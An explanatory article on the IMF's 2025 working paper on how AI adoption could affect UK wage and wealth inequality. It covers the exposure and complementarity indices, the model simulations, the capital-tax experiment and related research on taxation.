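# "AI Adoption and Inequality": the IMF's 2025 working paper on AI, wages and wealth

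## From scoring jobs to modelling inequality, 2021 to 2024

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), by Emma Rockall, Marina M. Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect wages and wealth in the United Kingdom. The authors find that AI could narrow wage inequality because it takes over some of high earners' tasks. But they find it could also widen wealth inequality, because it raises the return on capital (the yearly income from a unit of productive assets such as company shares), and high earners hold far more capital than others. They use British household data, fit their model to the British economy, and give no results for the United States.

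The paper draws on economists' scores of how far AI can do the work in different occupations, and on their models of how automation moves income from workers to owners of capital. IMF staff combined the two approaches in a January 2024 note, which previewed the UK model and gave the exposure figures the Fund still cites.

### Exposure and complementarity

Exposure means how far AI can do the things an occupation requires, whether it then replaces the worker or helps. The measure that the IMF adopted is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They started from ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, language modelling and abstract strategy games. Against these they set 52 human abilities, from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness,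 with which O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes more than 800 jobs. Crowd-sourced survey answers supplied a score for how closely each application relates to each ability, and the sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure. A job's score is an average over the 52 abilities, weighted towards those that matter most in the job:

AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

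Here A is the exposure of an ability, L its prevalence in the job and I its importance there. With these weights, surgeons score much higher than meat slaughterers. Both jobs need steady hands and fine dexterity, but surgery also requires deductive reasoning and problem solving. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest, while dancers and fitness instructors ranked near the bottom. The index covers only software that finds patterns and makes predictions, not robots.

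Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open what happens to the worker. Their later paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), gives the example of telemarketing. Software could feed a human caller prompts during a conversation, or a bot could make the call itself, and the job's exposure score is the same either way. They also recalculated the index counting only language modelling. Telemarketers moved to first place, but the new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones, so the ranking as a whole barely changed. Better-paid occupations in the United States tended to be more exposed, whereas earlier automation had hit workers in the middle and lower parts of the pay scale.

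The index doesn't show whether high exposure is bad for a well-paid worker. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to address this with a second index that measures complementarity, or how likely AI is to raise a worker's productivity instead of replacing the worker. They reasoned that complementarity depends less on a job's tasks than on its setting. For example, people may not accept an unsupervised machine where an error could kill someone, however well the machine performs.

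The complementarity score, θ, has six components. The first five come from O*NET, which also scores occupations on 57 "work contexts". θ uses 11 that seemed relevant, in five groups: face-to-face contact and public speaking; responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health; outdoor work and physical closeness to others; the seriousness of errors and the freedom and frequency of decisions; and how automated and how structured the work already is. The sixth component is the amount of education and training the job requires, on the theory that long training leaves room to teach people to work with AI. θ is the simple average of the six components, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

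The adjusted measure of exposure (C-AIOE) marks down the original score according to θ:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

θmin is the lowest score of any occupation, 0.31. Hand cutters and trimmers therefore keep their full exposure, an occupation with the median θ keeps 73 percent of it, and oral surgeons keep 53 percent. A high adjusted score points to a greater risk of replacement. (The IMF's 2024 note prints the formula without the inner bracket, which gives wrong values.)

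Judges and clerks are the standard illustration. Both work with text all day, and AI can do much of what they do. But few societies would let software sentence someone on its own, so AI is more likely to speed up a judge's work than to take it over. Clerks don't have that protection. After the adjustment, managers and professionals drop down the exposure ranking and clerical workers rise to the top.

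Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 11 contexts used in θ by their own judgement. They left out one component at a time and found that none of them drove the results, but this test cannot show that the contexts were the right ones. The more serious weakness is that the protection θ measures depends largely on public attitudes and AI's error rate, both of which can change. They expected complementarity to offer less protection as the technology became more accurate and people came to trust it. They also warned that a high score protects the occupation more than the person in it, since a lawyer who cannot work with AI may still lose out to one who can.

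### Why automation can raise the return on wealth

Exposure and complementarity relate to wages. The link to wealth comes from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), which studies the earlier wave of machines and software that replaced routine tasks. It focuses on the capital share, the part of national income paid to owners of capital; the rest is the labour share. When a machine takes over a task from a person, the capital share rises.

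In the standard textbook model of growth, automation does little lasting good to owners of capital. Firms want more machines, which raises the return on capital, and households respond by saving more until the return falls back to where it started. In the long run, households supply as much capital as firms want at that return, so the gains from automation end up in wages.

Moll and colleagues changed one assumption. In their model every household runs a constant risk of losing its whole fortune and having to start again from nothing. Nobody takes this literally. It stands in for the many ways in which families fail to keep their wealth over time and across generations. Because fortunes keep disappearing, savings never fully catch up with the extra demand for machines, and households hold more capital only if it pays more. The result is a short formula:

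r − ρ = p × σ × α

The left side is the gap between the return on wealth, r, and the rate at which households discount the future, ρ. On the right, p is the yearly risk of losing everything, σ measures how reluctant households are to shift consumption over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation. If p is zero, there is no gap, which is the textbook case. If p is positive, a higher capital share permanently raises the return, so people who already own a lot grow richer faster. Because part of the gain from automation goes to them, less is left for wages, which can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

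To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a fuller version of the model to the United States between 1980 and 2014, when the capital share in the non-financial corporate sector rose from 34.5 to 42.8 percent. They compared the economy's long-run steady states, reached after all adjustment, before and after the automation of routine jobs. In the model, real wages fell for workers below the 80th percentile of the wage distribution, by as much as 10 percent around the 25th percentile, and rose by 7 percent at the 95th. With capital income included, households in the lower half of the income distribution lost 5 to 10 percent, while the top 0.1 percent gained 55 percent. An index of inequality among the very highest incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about 70 percent of the actual rise.

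It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because the calibration attributes the whole fall in the labour share to automation. The authors acknowledge that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have had the same effect on wealth at the top. An obvious objection is that interest rates fell for most of the period. They reply that the rate on safe bonds is the wrong one to look at. Returns on American business capital rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020, and rich households own businesses, often with borrowed money, so cheap credit raised their returns further. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why top inequality rose, but not of how fast, because it grows much more slowly in the model than it did in the data.

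### The exposure figures of January 2024

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff discussion note, applied the two indices to employment data from 142 countries. The 2025 paper's three authors were among the note's eight. The note estimated that about 40 percent of workers worldwide were in highly exposed occupations. The share was 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. In advanced economies, 27 percent of workers were in exposed jobs with high complementarity, where AI would more likely help them, and 33 percent were in exposed jobs with low complementarity, where it would more likely replace them.

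An occupation counts as having high exposure or high complementarity if it scores above the median occupation on that measure. About half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition. The 60 percent figure means that six in ten workers in advanced economies hold jobs in the more exposed half of occupations, not that AI can do 60 percent of the work. If an advance in AI raised every score equally, the figure would not change. Three months earlier, Pizzinelli and colleagues had cautioned that the exposure index can show which occupations are more exposed than others but not how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. The note repeats that the measures are relative, but its summary opens with the 40 percent figure.

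Dividing jobs into high and low exposure at the median is also imprecise for jobs near the cutoff. The 2023 paper puts surgeons in the low-exposure group, but the 2024 note lists them among its examples of high exposure.

The comparison across incomes is more reliable because it depends only on a ranking. Using detailed surveys from six countries, including the UK and the US, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that jobs with high exposure and low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across the pay scale, while those with high exposure and high complementarity clustered among the best paid. Earlier automation had mostly threatened middle-paid jobs. On these estimates, AI puts people at risk at every level of pay, and those most likely to gain are already near the top. In the UK, however, complementarity levels off among the highest earners.

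The IMF still uses the headline numbers. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated the 40 and 60 percent figures in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), an October 2026 article that links to the January 2024 note. allAfrica (2026) reported that she gave 23 percent for low-income countries at the Fund's annual meetings that month, whereas the note gave 26 percent. These figures are best read as estimates of their time, because the exposure scores date from 2021 and the complementarity scores rest on what seemed socially acceptable in 2023.

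Newer research gives further reason for caution. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) attributes the largest gap between its index and the leading 2023 index to how much weight each gives to software that nobody has built yet, a choice that no data can settle. IMF economists have also begun to measure AI's actual use instead of its potential. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) values the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP.

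### The first simulations for the UK

Exposure scores cannot measure how incomes change once firms, savers and workers all respond. To model those changes, Cazzaniga and colleagues adapted the model of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, replacing exposure to routine automation with exposure to AI, and fitted it to the UK. They also defined exposed jobs differently for this exercise, as those in the most exposed occupations that together make up 30 percent of hours worked, to allow a comparison with earlier automation.

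"AI Adoption and Inequality" models three scenarios, which differ in how much AI helps the workers it complements. In each, AI lowers the labour share by 5.5 percentage points, the same as the fall in the UK between 1980 and 2014. That figure is an assumption based on history, and the model doesn't predict whether AI's effect will be that large. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything.

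With low complementarity, output rises by almost 10 percent from its level before AI. High earners lose more tasks than others and gain little in return, so inequality in labour income falls. With high complementarity, output rises by about as much, but demand shifts towards the jobs that AI supports, which are mostly well paid. The total income of low earners falls by 2 percent while that of top earners rises by almost 8 percent, and inequality in labour income increases.

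The most favourable scenario adds a general boost to productivity, assumed to raise its yearly growth by close to 1.5 percentage points over the first ten years. Output is then 16 percent higher in the new steady state. Everybody gains, but the gap still widens because the gains range from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for high earners. The authors took the size of the boost from the lower end of company-level studies. Gains found in single firms may not carry over to a whole economy, and much of the favourable result depends on whether they do.

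In all three scenarios, interest rates rise by almost 0.4 percentage points, owners of assets earn more, and wealth inequality goes up. Even where top earners' wages fall, their capital income more than makes up for the loss. The simulations leave taxes and benefits unchanged and assume that firms adopt AI to its full potential.

Two further runs help show what drives the wage result. When the authors let AI displace everyone's tasks equally but kept complementarity highest among the well paid, inequality in labour income rose. When they switched complementarity off and let displacement grow with income, as the exposure data suggest, income inequality fell. The direction of the effect on wages therefore depends on how strongly AI supports the workers whose tasks it also displaces, which nobody had measured directly in 2024. In the 2025 paper, by contrast, wage inequality still falls slightly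 when Rockall and colleagues allow for complementarity.

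## The April 2025 paper: how AI changes wages and wealth in the model

In Britain, the higher a worker's income, the more likely it is that AI can do much of their work. The wage result in the 2025 paper depends on this pattern, which Rockall and colleagues found in the Wealth and Assets Survey. In this survey, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks households about their jobs, pay and assets. The researchers used interviews from April 2016 to March 2020, stopping there to exclude the pandemic. Their sample has 28,588 working-age employees in 14,780 households.

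### Exposure and wealth in the British data

As in the 2024 preview, workers count as exposed if they are in the occupations with the highest AIOE scores that together account for 30 percent of hours worked. By this definition, about 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are exposed, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. The IMF's separate estimate that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed covers workers at all levels of pay and uses a looser test.

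The authors repeated the exercise with an index of routine work, to compare AI with the earlier wave of automation. The pattern was the reverse of the one for AI, with nearly half of the lowest-income workers in exposed jobs but fewer than a fifth of high-income workers. Both cut-offs are 30 percent of hours, so AI and automation affect the same amount of work by construction and differ only in who does that work. The results are similar for households, because people in exposed jobs tend to live with others in exposed jobs.

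High earners also hold most of the wealth, and they keep a much larger share of it in risky assets, which could gain from AI. The authors class company shares, corporate bonds and defined-contribution pensions, whose value depends on investments, as risky. They class property, cash, government bonds and defined-benefit pensions, which promise a fixed income, as safe. The survey leaves out gains on investments that people have not yet sold, so it probably understates how much high earners make from capital.

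Two months after the paper came out, the Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the survey's status as accredited official statistics (*Statistics from the Wealth and Assets Survey*, 2025). It put the response rate for 2020–22 at 41 percent, 17 points lower than in the 2018–20 round, the last one the paper uses. An official notice, *Applying updated pension methodology to household total wealth in Great Britain estimates*, set July 2026 as the date for revised pension values from the 2018–20 round. These problems affect the exact amounts more than the basic finding that high earners own most of the wealth.

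### From tasks to wages

The model sorts workers into groups, one for each percentile of income. Each group makes its own product, which requires a range of tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, does a share α of those tasks and people do the rest. Buyers spend a fixed share η of national income on each group's product. Of that money, the share α goes to owners of capital and the remainder to the group's workers. If the group has l workers and national output is Y, the wage is

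w = (1 − α) × (η / l) × Y

AI raises α in the exposed groups, which pushes their wages down. Because the model assumes that capital does an automated task more cheaply than a person, AI also raises Y, which pushes everyone's wages up. Moll and colleagues had set the cost of labour in such tasks 30 percent above that of capital, based on studies of industrial robots. Rockall and colleagues kept that figure for AI, although software that drafts contracts may save much more or much less than a robot that welds.

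The authors also assume the size of the rise in α. They keep the preview's figure of 5.5 percentage points for the whole economy and spread it over 2014 to 2048 to match the length of the 1980 to 2014 period. The model compares two steady states, so 2048 is not a forecast of when the effects will arrive.

A formula from Moll and colleagues' study of automation divides this rise among the groups:

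1/(1 − α₁) − 1/(1 − α₀) = ω × [1/(1 − ᾱ₁) − 1/(1 − ᾱ₀)]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the group's capital shares before and after AI, ᾱ₀ and ᾱ₁ are the corresponding shares for the whole economy, and ω is the group's exposure relative to the average. A group with no exposure keeps all its tasks.

An example with invented starting values shows the size of these effects. Suppose the capital share is 0.40 in every group and AI raises the economy-wide share to 0.455. For a group with twice the average exposure, roughly the position of workers at the 90th percentile, the share rises from 0.40 to 0.50 under the formula. If output rises by 10.6 percent, as in the paper's baseline result, the group's wage is (0.50 / 0.60) × 1.106, or 0.922, times its original level, a loss of 7.8 percent. Output would have to rise by 20 percent for these workers to break even. An unexposed group gains the full 10.6 percent,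 and a group with half the average exposure, like workers at the 10th percentile, gains about 5 percent.

Complementarity enters the model as a rise in η. The workers do fewer tasks, but buyers spend more on what they make. If η rises by 10 percent for the exposed group in the example, its wage is 1.4 percent higher instead of 7.8 percent lower. The shares must still add up to one, so spending on other groups has to fall. If η drops by 10 percent for the unexposed group, its gain of 10.6 percent becomes a loss of about half a percent, so low earners can lose out even if AI does none of their work.

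### Why owners of capital receive most of the gain

Most of the 10.6 percent rise in output in the model's baseline AI scenario comes from a larger stock of machines and software, which households must finance by saving. Total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, rises by only 1.4 percent.

They save more only if saving earns a higher return, because they risk losing everything. The authors call this loss a "wealth dissipation shock", an idea they took from Moll and colleagues. Both papers set the risk at 4.5 percent a year, so a fortune lasts about 22 years on average. The shock can stand for an owner who dies without passing on wealth, an heir who spends it all, or an investment that becomes obsolete.

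If the return rose by one percentage point from 4.5 percent, households would supply roughly 50 percent more capital. Moll and colleagues consider this a cautious setting, because much of the evidence suggests that saving responds less. The UK model uses the same figure as their US calibration.

Even a small rise in the return can absorb most of a productivity gain. In any competitive economy of this kind, to a close approximation,

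productivity growth = (1 − α) × wage growth + α × growth in the cost of using capital

In the baseline AI scenario, productivity rises by 1.4 percent and mean wages by 0.2 percent. With a capital share somewhat above 0.40, the yearly cost of using capital must then rise by about 3 percent. That cost starts at around 11.5 percent of the capital's value (a 6.5 percent return plus 5 percent depreciation). The increase is therefore only about a third of a percentage point, but it leaves the average worker with almost none of the productivity gain.

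The higher return also goes directly to few people, because only 10 percent of households in the model can invest in productive capital. The rest can hold only bonds, which pay less. The authors chose 10 percent so that the model would match the concentration of income at the top, but the division is sharper than in the survey, where anyone with a defined-contribution pension owns some risky assets.

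### Results with and without complementarity

Rockall and colleagues ran the model once for the earlier automation and three times for AI. The table gives the changes from one steady state to the next, with Gini coefficients and capital shares in percentage points (p.p.).

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output | Mean wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 p.p. | +6.89 p.p. | +5.5 p.p. | +9.6% | +0.2% |
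| AI, baseline | −1.73 p.p. | +7.18 p.p. | +5.5 p.p. | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 p.p. | +7.16 p.p. | +5.5 p.p. | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 p.p. | +7.16 p.p. | +5.5 p.p. | +12.2% | +1.6% |

In the baseline, AI reverses more than four-fifths of the rise in wage inequality that the model attributes to automation. Low earners gain from higher output, while high earners lose tasks to AI. The highest earners still gain overall because their extra capital income is larger than their lost wages.

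The change in the wealth Gini hardly differs between the four runs. The return on capital in this model depends on the capital share of the whole economy, and every run assumes the same 5.5-point rise in that share, so it matters little for wealth whether AI takes tasks from lawyers or automation takes them from machine operators. The size of the wealth effect comes mostly from this assumption about history, while the exposure data determine the direction of the wage effect. The baseline wage result is therefore better supported than the wealth result, but only if exposure means that workers lose tasks.

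Complementarity removes nearly all of the fall in wage inequality, because high earners lose less and low earners gain less or even lose. Adding higher productivity makes all workers better off but does not change either Gini coefficient. In the wage equation, productivity acts through Y, which multiplies every group's wage by the same factor.

A change of 0.22 points is so close to zero that its sign should carry little weight. In the January 2024 preview, strong complementarity raised wage inequality, and Cazzaniga and colleagues repeated that finding in later slides. Neither the note nor the 2025 paper explains why the results differ. Rockall and colleagues cite the note's warning that strong complementarity could widen inequality and describe their findings as complementing it, but they don't mention that their result has the opposite sign.

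The most likely explanation is that the authors assumed a weaker effect. The preview simulated both mild and strong complementarity, whereas the 2025 paper uses a single strength. It multiplies each group's η by 1 + θ, where θ is the complementarity score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Even a group consisting only of oral surgeons, the job with the highest score, would gain only about 13 percent in weight relative to a group with median scores, and real income groups differ far less. A stronger link between θ and pay could turn the small fall into a rise. The authors acknowledge this possibility in their introduction, writing that complementarity limits how far wage inequality may shrink, "if decreasing at all".

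### What the model leaves out

Nobody in the model becomes unemployed or changes occupation. When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker stays in the job at a lower wage. Rockall and colleagues assume this to keep the model tractable. They say the results describe an economy where changing occupation is very costly or no policies help people retrain.

This is a strong assumption over 34 years. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that about 30 percent of British graduates and 27 percent of other workers changed occupation in an average year. If exposed workers could move, high earners would lose less and competition for the unexposed jobs would hold down pay there, so wage inequality would probably fall by less than 1.73 points. The model also spreads losses evenly across everyone in an income group. Layoffs would concentrate them on a few people, and a comparison of group averages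 would miss this.

The model also keeps the set of occupations fixed. The authors accept that their estimates may therefore understate AI's benefits for workers, since the internet created jobs that few could have predicted, such as app developer and social media manager. That is a reasonable point about the average wage, but the effect on inequality would depend on who got the new jobs.

The model also gives each occupation a single exposure score, so it treats two accountants alike even if AI takes over one's work and makes the other more productive. The authors call their approach a first-order approximation and acknowledge that even highly exposed occupations can include both tasks that AI replaces and tasks that it supports. Such differences could widen pay gaps within an occupation while the gaps between occupations narrow.

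The household data exclude self-employed people and entrepreneurs because their incomes are hard to measure and the authors wanted to study people who live mainly on wages. The exclusion affects both ends of the distribution. Business owners are among those with most to gain from higher returns on capital, while Teichgräber and Van Reenen (2022) found that the growing number of self-employed people who work alone have relatively low incomes. Retired people, who live on pensions and savings, are missing too.

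### The size of the shock and the fit to past wages

Rockall and colleagues say that nobody knows how far AI will raise the capital share. They assume a rise of 5.5 points, the same as for automation, so that the two can be compared directly. The assumption works for that comparison, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting 7-point change in the wealth Gini as a forecast.

The historical figure is open to dispute. Teichgräber and Van Reenen corrected the UK labour share for self-employment and for non-wage costs such as employers' pension contributions, and found that it fell by about 3.5 percentage points over four decades. The Economics Observatory's *What share of the economic pie goes to workers* describes the British share as relatively stable between 1981 and 2022, and the US share as declining substantially. Automation may not explain all of the fall. Cazzaniga and colleagues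 also list trade, higher profit margins and weaker unions as lesser causes. A smaller shock would reduce the fall in wage inequality and the rise in wealth inequality, but AI could equally have a larger effect than past automation did.

The authors varied three of their assumptions. A larger or smaller rise in the capital share changes how much better low earners' wages do than high earners' wages. A larger cost saving on each automated task raises everyone's wages and leaves inequality unchanged. If households respond less to higher returns, capital becomes more expensive, output and wages are lower, and people with the highest incomes gain more from their investments. The authors conclude that their results hold over a range of values. However, these tests only change numbers within the model, and none lets workers change jobs or new occupations appear.

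They also checked the automation version of the model against actual changes in UK wages between 1980 and 2014, using the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings. They judge the fit relatively good. The main error is at the bottom of the wage distribution, where wages held up better than the model predicts. They attribute this partly to the National Minimum Wage.

This check is useful but limited support for the idea that losing tasks lowers a group's relative pay. The authors set the overall shock to match history, so only the pattern across income groups could turn out wrong. Other changes in the same decades, such as the decline of unions, may have contributed to that pattern. The check also concerns routine work, where many studies had already documented that machines displaced people. When the paper appeared, no comparable evidence supported its assumption that workers exposed to AI lose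 tasks.

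## When firms choose how much AI to adopt, and what a capital tax does

The baseline model assumes a fixed amount of AI adoption, so it cannot show whether a tax would discourage firms from using AI. Rockall and colleagues therefore built an extended model in which firms compare costs before adopting it. This model predicts that the capital share will rise almost twice as much as they had assumed, and that wealth inequality will also increase almost twice as much. In this model, a 15 percent tax on capital reduces wealth inequality but lowers output by 26.9 percent, a figure that is hard to reconcile with others in the paper.

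### How firms decide

In the extended model, every occupation has many simple tasks and a few complex ones. A person needs the same amount of labour for any task, but a machine needs more capital as complexity rises. The authors assume that a task twice as complex takes eight times as much capital. Firms therefore give simple tasks to machines and complex ones to people. The two cost the same at the threshold q*:

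q* = (w / R)^(1/λ)

Here w is the wage, adjusted for how productive labour is relative to capital, R is the cost of using capital, and λ, set at 3, measures how fast the need for capital rises with complexity. Machines do more of the work when wages are higher.

AI enters as a technology that reduces the capital a task requires. For each task, a firm decides whether to pay for AI and how much to buy, for example a more powerful model. Existing software already does the simplest tasks so cheaply that AI isn't worth the expense, and people remain cheaper for the most complex ones. Adoption takes place in between, and the tasks just above the old threshold pass from people to machines. The new threshold is

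q* = b^(−β/λ) × (w / R)^((1+β)/λ)

where b is the unit cost of adoption and β measures how much AI helps in that occupation. The authors set β in proportion to the occupation's exposure. Dividing the new threshold by the old one shows that AI raises it by a factor of (w / (R × b))^(β/λ). Adoption therefore pays only if w/R is greater than b, and its effect grows with both pay and exposure.

For example, suppose b falls by 80 percent while wages and the cost of capital stay the same. In a well-paid occupation with twice the average exposure, where AI is just about to become worth buying, the threshold rises by 24 percent. In an equally exposed occupation that pays half as much, it rises by 13 percent. In one that pays less than a fifth as much, firms do not adopt AI. High earners in Britain are also the most exposed to AI, so the effects of pay and exposure reinforce each other. In the earlier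 wave of automation they worked against each other, because the most exposed workers were badly paid.

### Larger effects on wages and wealth

The authors first fitted the extended model to 1980 to 2014. They set the initial cost of automation just high enough that no firm adopted it, then cut that cost by 80 percent to match the fall in the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots in the UK reported by Graetz and Michaels. For AI, they switched to the AI exposure index and assumed another 80 percent fall between 2014 and 2048. The table compares the results with those of the baseline model.

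| Change between steady states | AI, extended model | AI, baseline model | Automation, extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (p.p.) | +10.2 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Output (%) | +20.7 | +10.6 | +9.6 |
| Wage Gini (p.p.) | −3.91 | −1.73 | +2.16 |
| Wealth Gini (p.p.) | +13.67 | +7.18 | +6.92 |
| Mean wages (%) | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Low earners gain more than in the baseline because output grows more. High earners lose more of their wages, but for those at the very top, capital income more than offsets the loss. Total factor productivity rises by only 1.7 percent, so most of the extra output again comes from additional capital, and the owners of that capital receive the income.

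In both AI runs, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each one-point rise in the capital share. The wealth result therefore still depends on how far the capital share rises, and that now depends on the assumed fall in the cost of adoption. The authors chose a fall of 80 percent to make AI comparable with automation, but nothing ties the cost of adopting AI to the price of factory robots. They got similar results when they started the AI run from 1980 conditions, but they report no run with a larger or smaller fall in cost.

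They also report no run that combines the adoption decision with complementarity. Complementarity removed nearly all of the fall in wage inequality in the baseline, so the 3.91-point drop is probably near the upper end of what this approach would give for an 80 percent fall in cost.

### The 15 percent capital tax

The tax makes firms pay 15 percent more for the use of capital. The government divides the revenue equally among all households as a universal basic income (UBI). The revenue equals 5.6 percent of pre-tax GDP under AI and 4.8 percent under automation. The next table shows how the tax changes the steady state under each technology.

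| Effect of the tax | Under AI | Under automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output (%) | −26.9 | −15.5 |
| Mean wages (%) | −11.8 | −8.7 |
| Capital share (p.p.) | −1.60 | −0.80 |
| Wealth Gini (p.p.) | −3.74 | −2.12 |
| Wage Gini before the transfer (p.p.) | +0.70 | −0.34 |
| Wage Gini after the transfer (p.p.) | −3.44 | −3.83 |

Before the transfer, the tax increases wage inequality under AI because it slows adoption most in well-paid occupations. High earners keep more of their tasks, and low earners miss out on wage gains from higher output. The transfer more than reverses this, leaving the lowest earners better off than they would be without the tax. The average worker is worse off even with the transfer.

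AI raises the Gini coefficient for wealth inequality by 13.67 points and the tax lowers it by 3.74, leaving it almost 10 points higher than before AI. AI also raises output by 20.7 percent, but the tax then cuts it by 26.9 percent, leaving it about 12 percent lower than before AI.

The tax does not wipe out the benefits of AI. The capital share remains 8.6 points higher than before AI, so much of the adoption survives. Undoing all of AI's effect on output would lower output by only 17 percent, so a large part of the loss must come from the tax's effect on capital in general, including machines unrelated to AI. A fairer test would compare taxed economies with and without AI, but the paper does not report one.

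The paper describes the cost of the tax as nearly twice as large for AI as for automation, which is roughly true of output but not of wages. Part of the difference arises because capital accounts for a larger share of production after AI, so the same tax rate affects more of production.

### Problems with the cost estimate

In this model, total wages equal the labour share multiplied by output, and the number of workers is fixed. All the published results without the tax fit this rule, but those with the tax do not. The capital share falls by only 1.6 points under AI, so mean wages should fall almost as much as output, by about 24 percent, but the paper reports a fall of 11.8 percent.

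If the wage figure is correct, output falls by about 15 percent, and the economy with AI and the tax is about 3 percent larger than before AI instead of 12 percent smaller. The automation results have the same problem. The paper also says households lose more than twice as much income as the tax raises. A 15 percent fall in output would fit that statement better than a 26.9 percent fall, which is nearly five times the revenue. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so 26.9 percent is not a reliable estimate until someone resolves it.

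The main text and the appendix also treat the tax differently. In the main text, the tax does not directly change the level of complexity at which AI becomes worth buying, but an equation in the appendix includes the tax in that threshold. The main text seems to be right. Firms in the model pay for AI in units of capital, so the tax raises the cost of old and new machines by the same proportion and cancels out when firms choose between them. By that reasoning, the tax shouldn't directly affect how much AI a firm buys for a given task either, yet it does in both versions. The appendix also deducts the tax from households' returns, which the main text does not. Charging firms the tax and also deducting it from households' returns would tax capital twice.

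Other assumptions make the capital tax look damaging. The model has no existing taxes, and people work the same amount whatever they earn, so a tax on wages would not reduce output. Rockall and colleagues acknowledge that progressive income taxes might be more efficient, although these would not directly reduce the gap in capital income. They say a full analysis of the best tax is beyond the paper's scope. Comparing steady states also leaves out the years of adjustment, when households could spend more because they were saving less.

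### What kind of capital income to tax

Ten months before the paper appeared, IMF staff had recommended higher taxes on capital income in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024). Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues advised against a special tax on AI, because governments would struggle to define which assets displace workers and companies could relabel those assets or move them abroad. But they wanted countries to reverse the long decline in general taxes on capital. In advanced economies, average tax rates on capital and labour were similar in the early 1980s. By 2018 the rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower, and the UK was among the countries where the capital rate had fallen significantly.

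The two IMF publications disagree less than they appear to, because they consider different taxes. Brollo and colleagues emphasise excess profits, capital gains and tax evasion. In the 2025 model, competition removes all excess profits, so the tax falls on the normal return, the minimum that investors require to invest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that taxing the normal return discourages saving, whereas taxing profits above it, known as rents, does not. They advise governments to avoid taxing the normal return and to tax rents heavily where they can, though they concede that high profits may be a reward for risk and that not all experts would exempt the normal return. If a few companies earn large rents from AI, governments could raise part of the revenue with much less economic harm than the 2025 experiment suggests.

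A tax on profits might not slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a proportional tax takes the same fraction of profit however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable. A charge on each unit of automation does. The IMF model's tax works more like such a charge, because it makes capital more expensive relative to labour. A profit tax would therefore be the better option for a government that wants revenue without slower adoption, but it would do little to prevent layoffs.

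### What existing taxes change

Whether slower adoption is harmful also depends on how the tax system already treats machines and workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes are biased against labour and have encouraged too much automation. If so, a modest increase in capital taxes could correct that bias before it created a new distortion. The IMF experiment cannot capture this effect because it starts from an economy without taxes.

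The American finding does not apply everywhere. Brollo and colleagues compared 85 economies and found that most taxed investment in software and computer hardware more heavily than investment in buildings. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands were among the exceptions in 2022. They suggested that countries with tax breaks for software and hardware reconsider them, and warned that countries that tax these investments more heavily could hold back useful investment in AI.

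Existing taxes also affect how much money governments have to redistribute. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation moves income towards capital, where it is taxed less. In their main scenario, output grows by 12 percent, but deficits widen by nearly 1 percent of value added if tax rates stay the same and public services keep up with demand. If governments freeze the real level of services instead, deficits shrink by 1.5 percent. The wider deficits when services grow are a reason to find new revenue, but they do not show whether capital taxes are the best source.

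Estimates of the best tax rates on capital income and robots are low. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, used a model fitted to the American economy and found that both rates should be zero, because lost investment outweighed the benefits of redistribution. In the paper's July version, the best rate on capital income is small but positive, and the best robot tax is still zero in the main case. These results concern machines that displace unskilled workers, whereas AI in the IMF model mainly displaces high earners. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work, a move the IMF model rules out.

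### Redistribution without a capital tax

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the workers who gain from AI. They treat AI as something that people build, not as a form of capital. Engineers and researchers benefit because AI companies compete to hire them and AI makes them more productive in other jobs. People whose work AI can do, such as customer service staff, must compete with it on price, so their wages fall as it improves. Pay for a third group, including teachers and nurses, grows in line with the economy.

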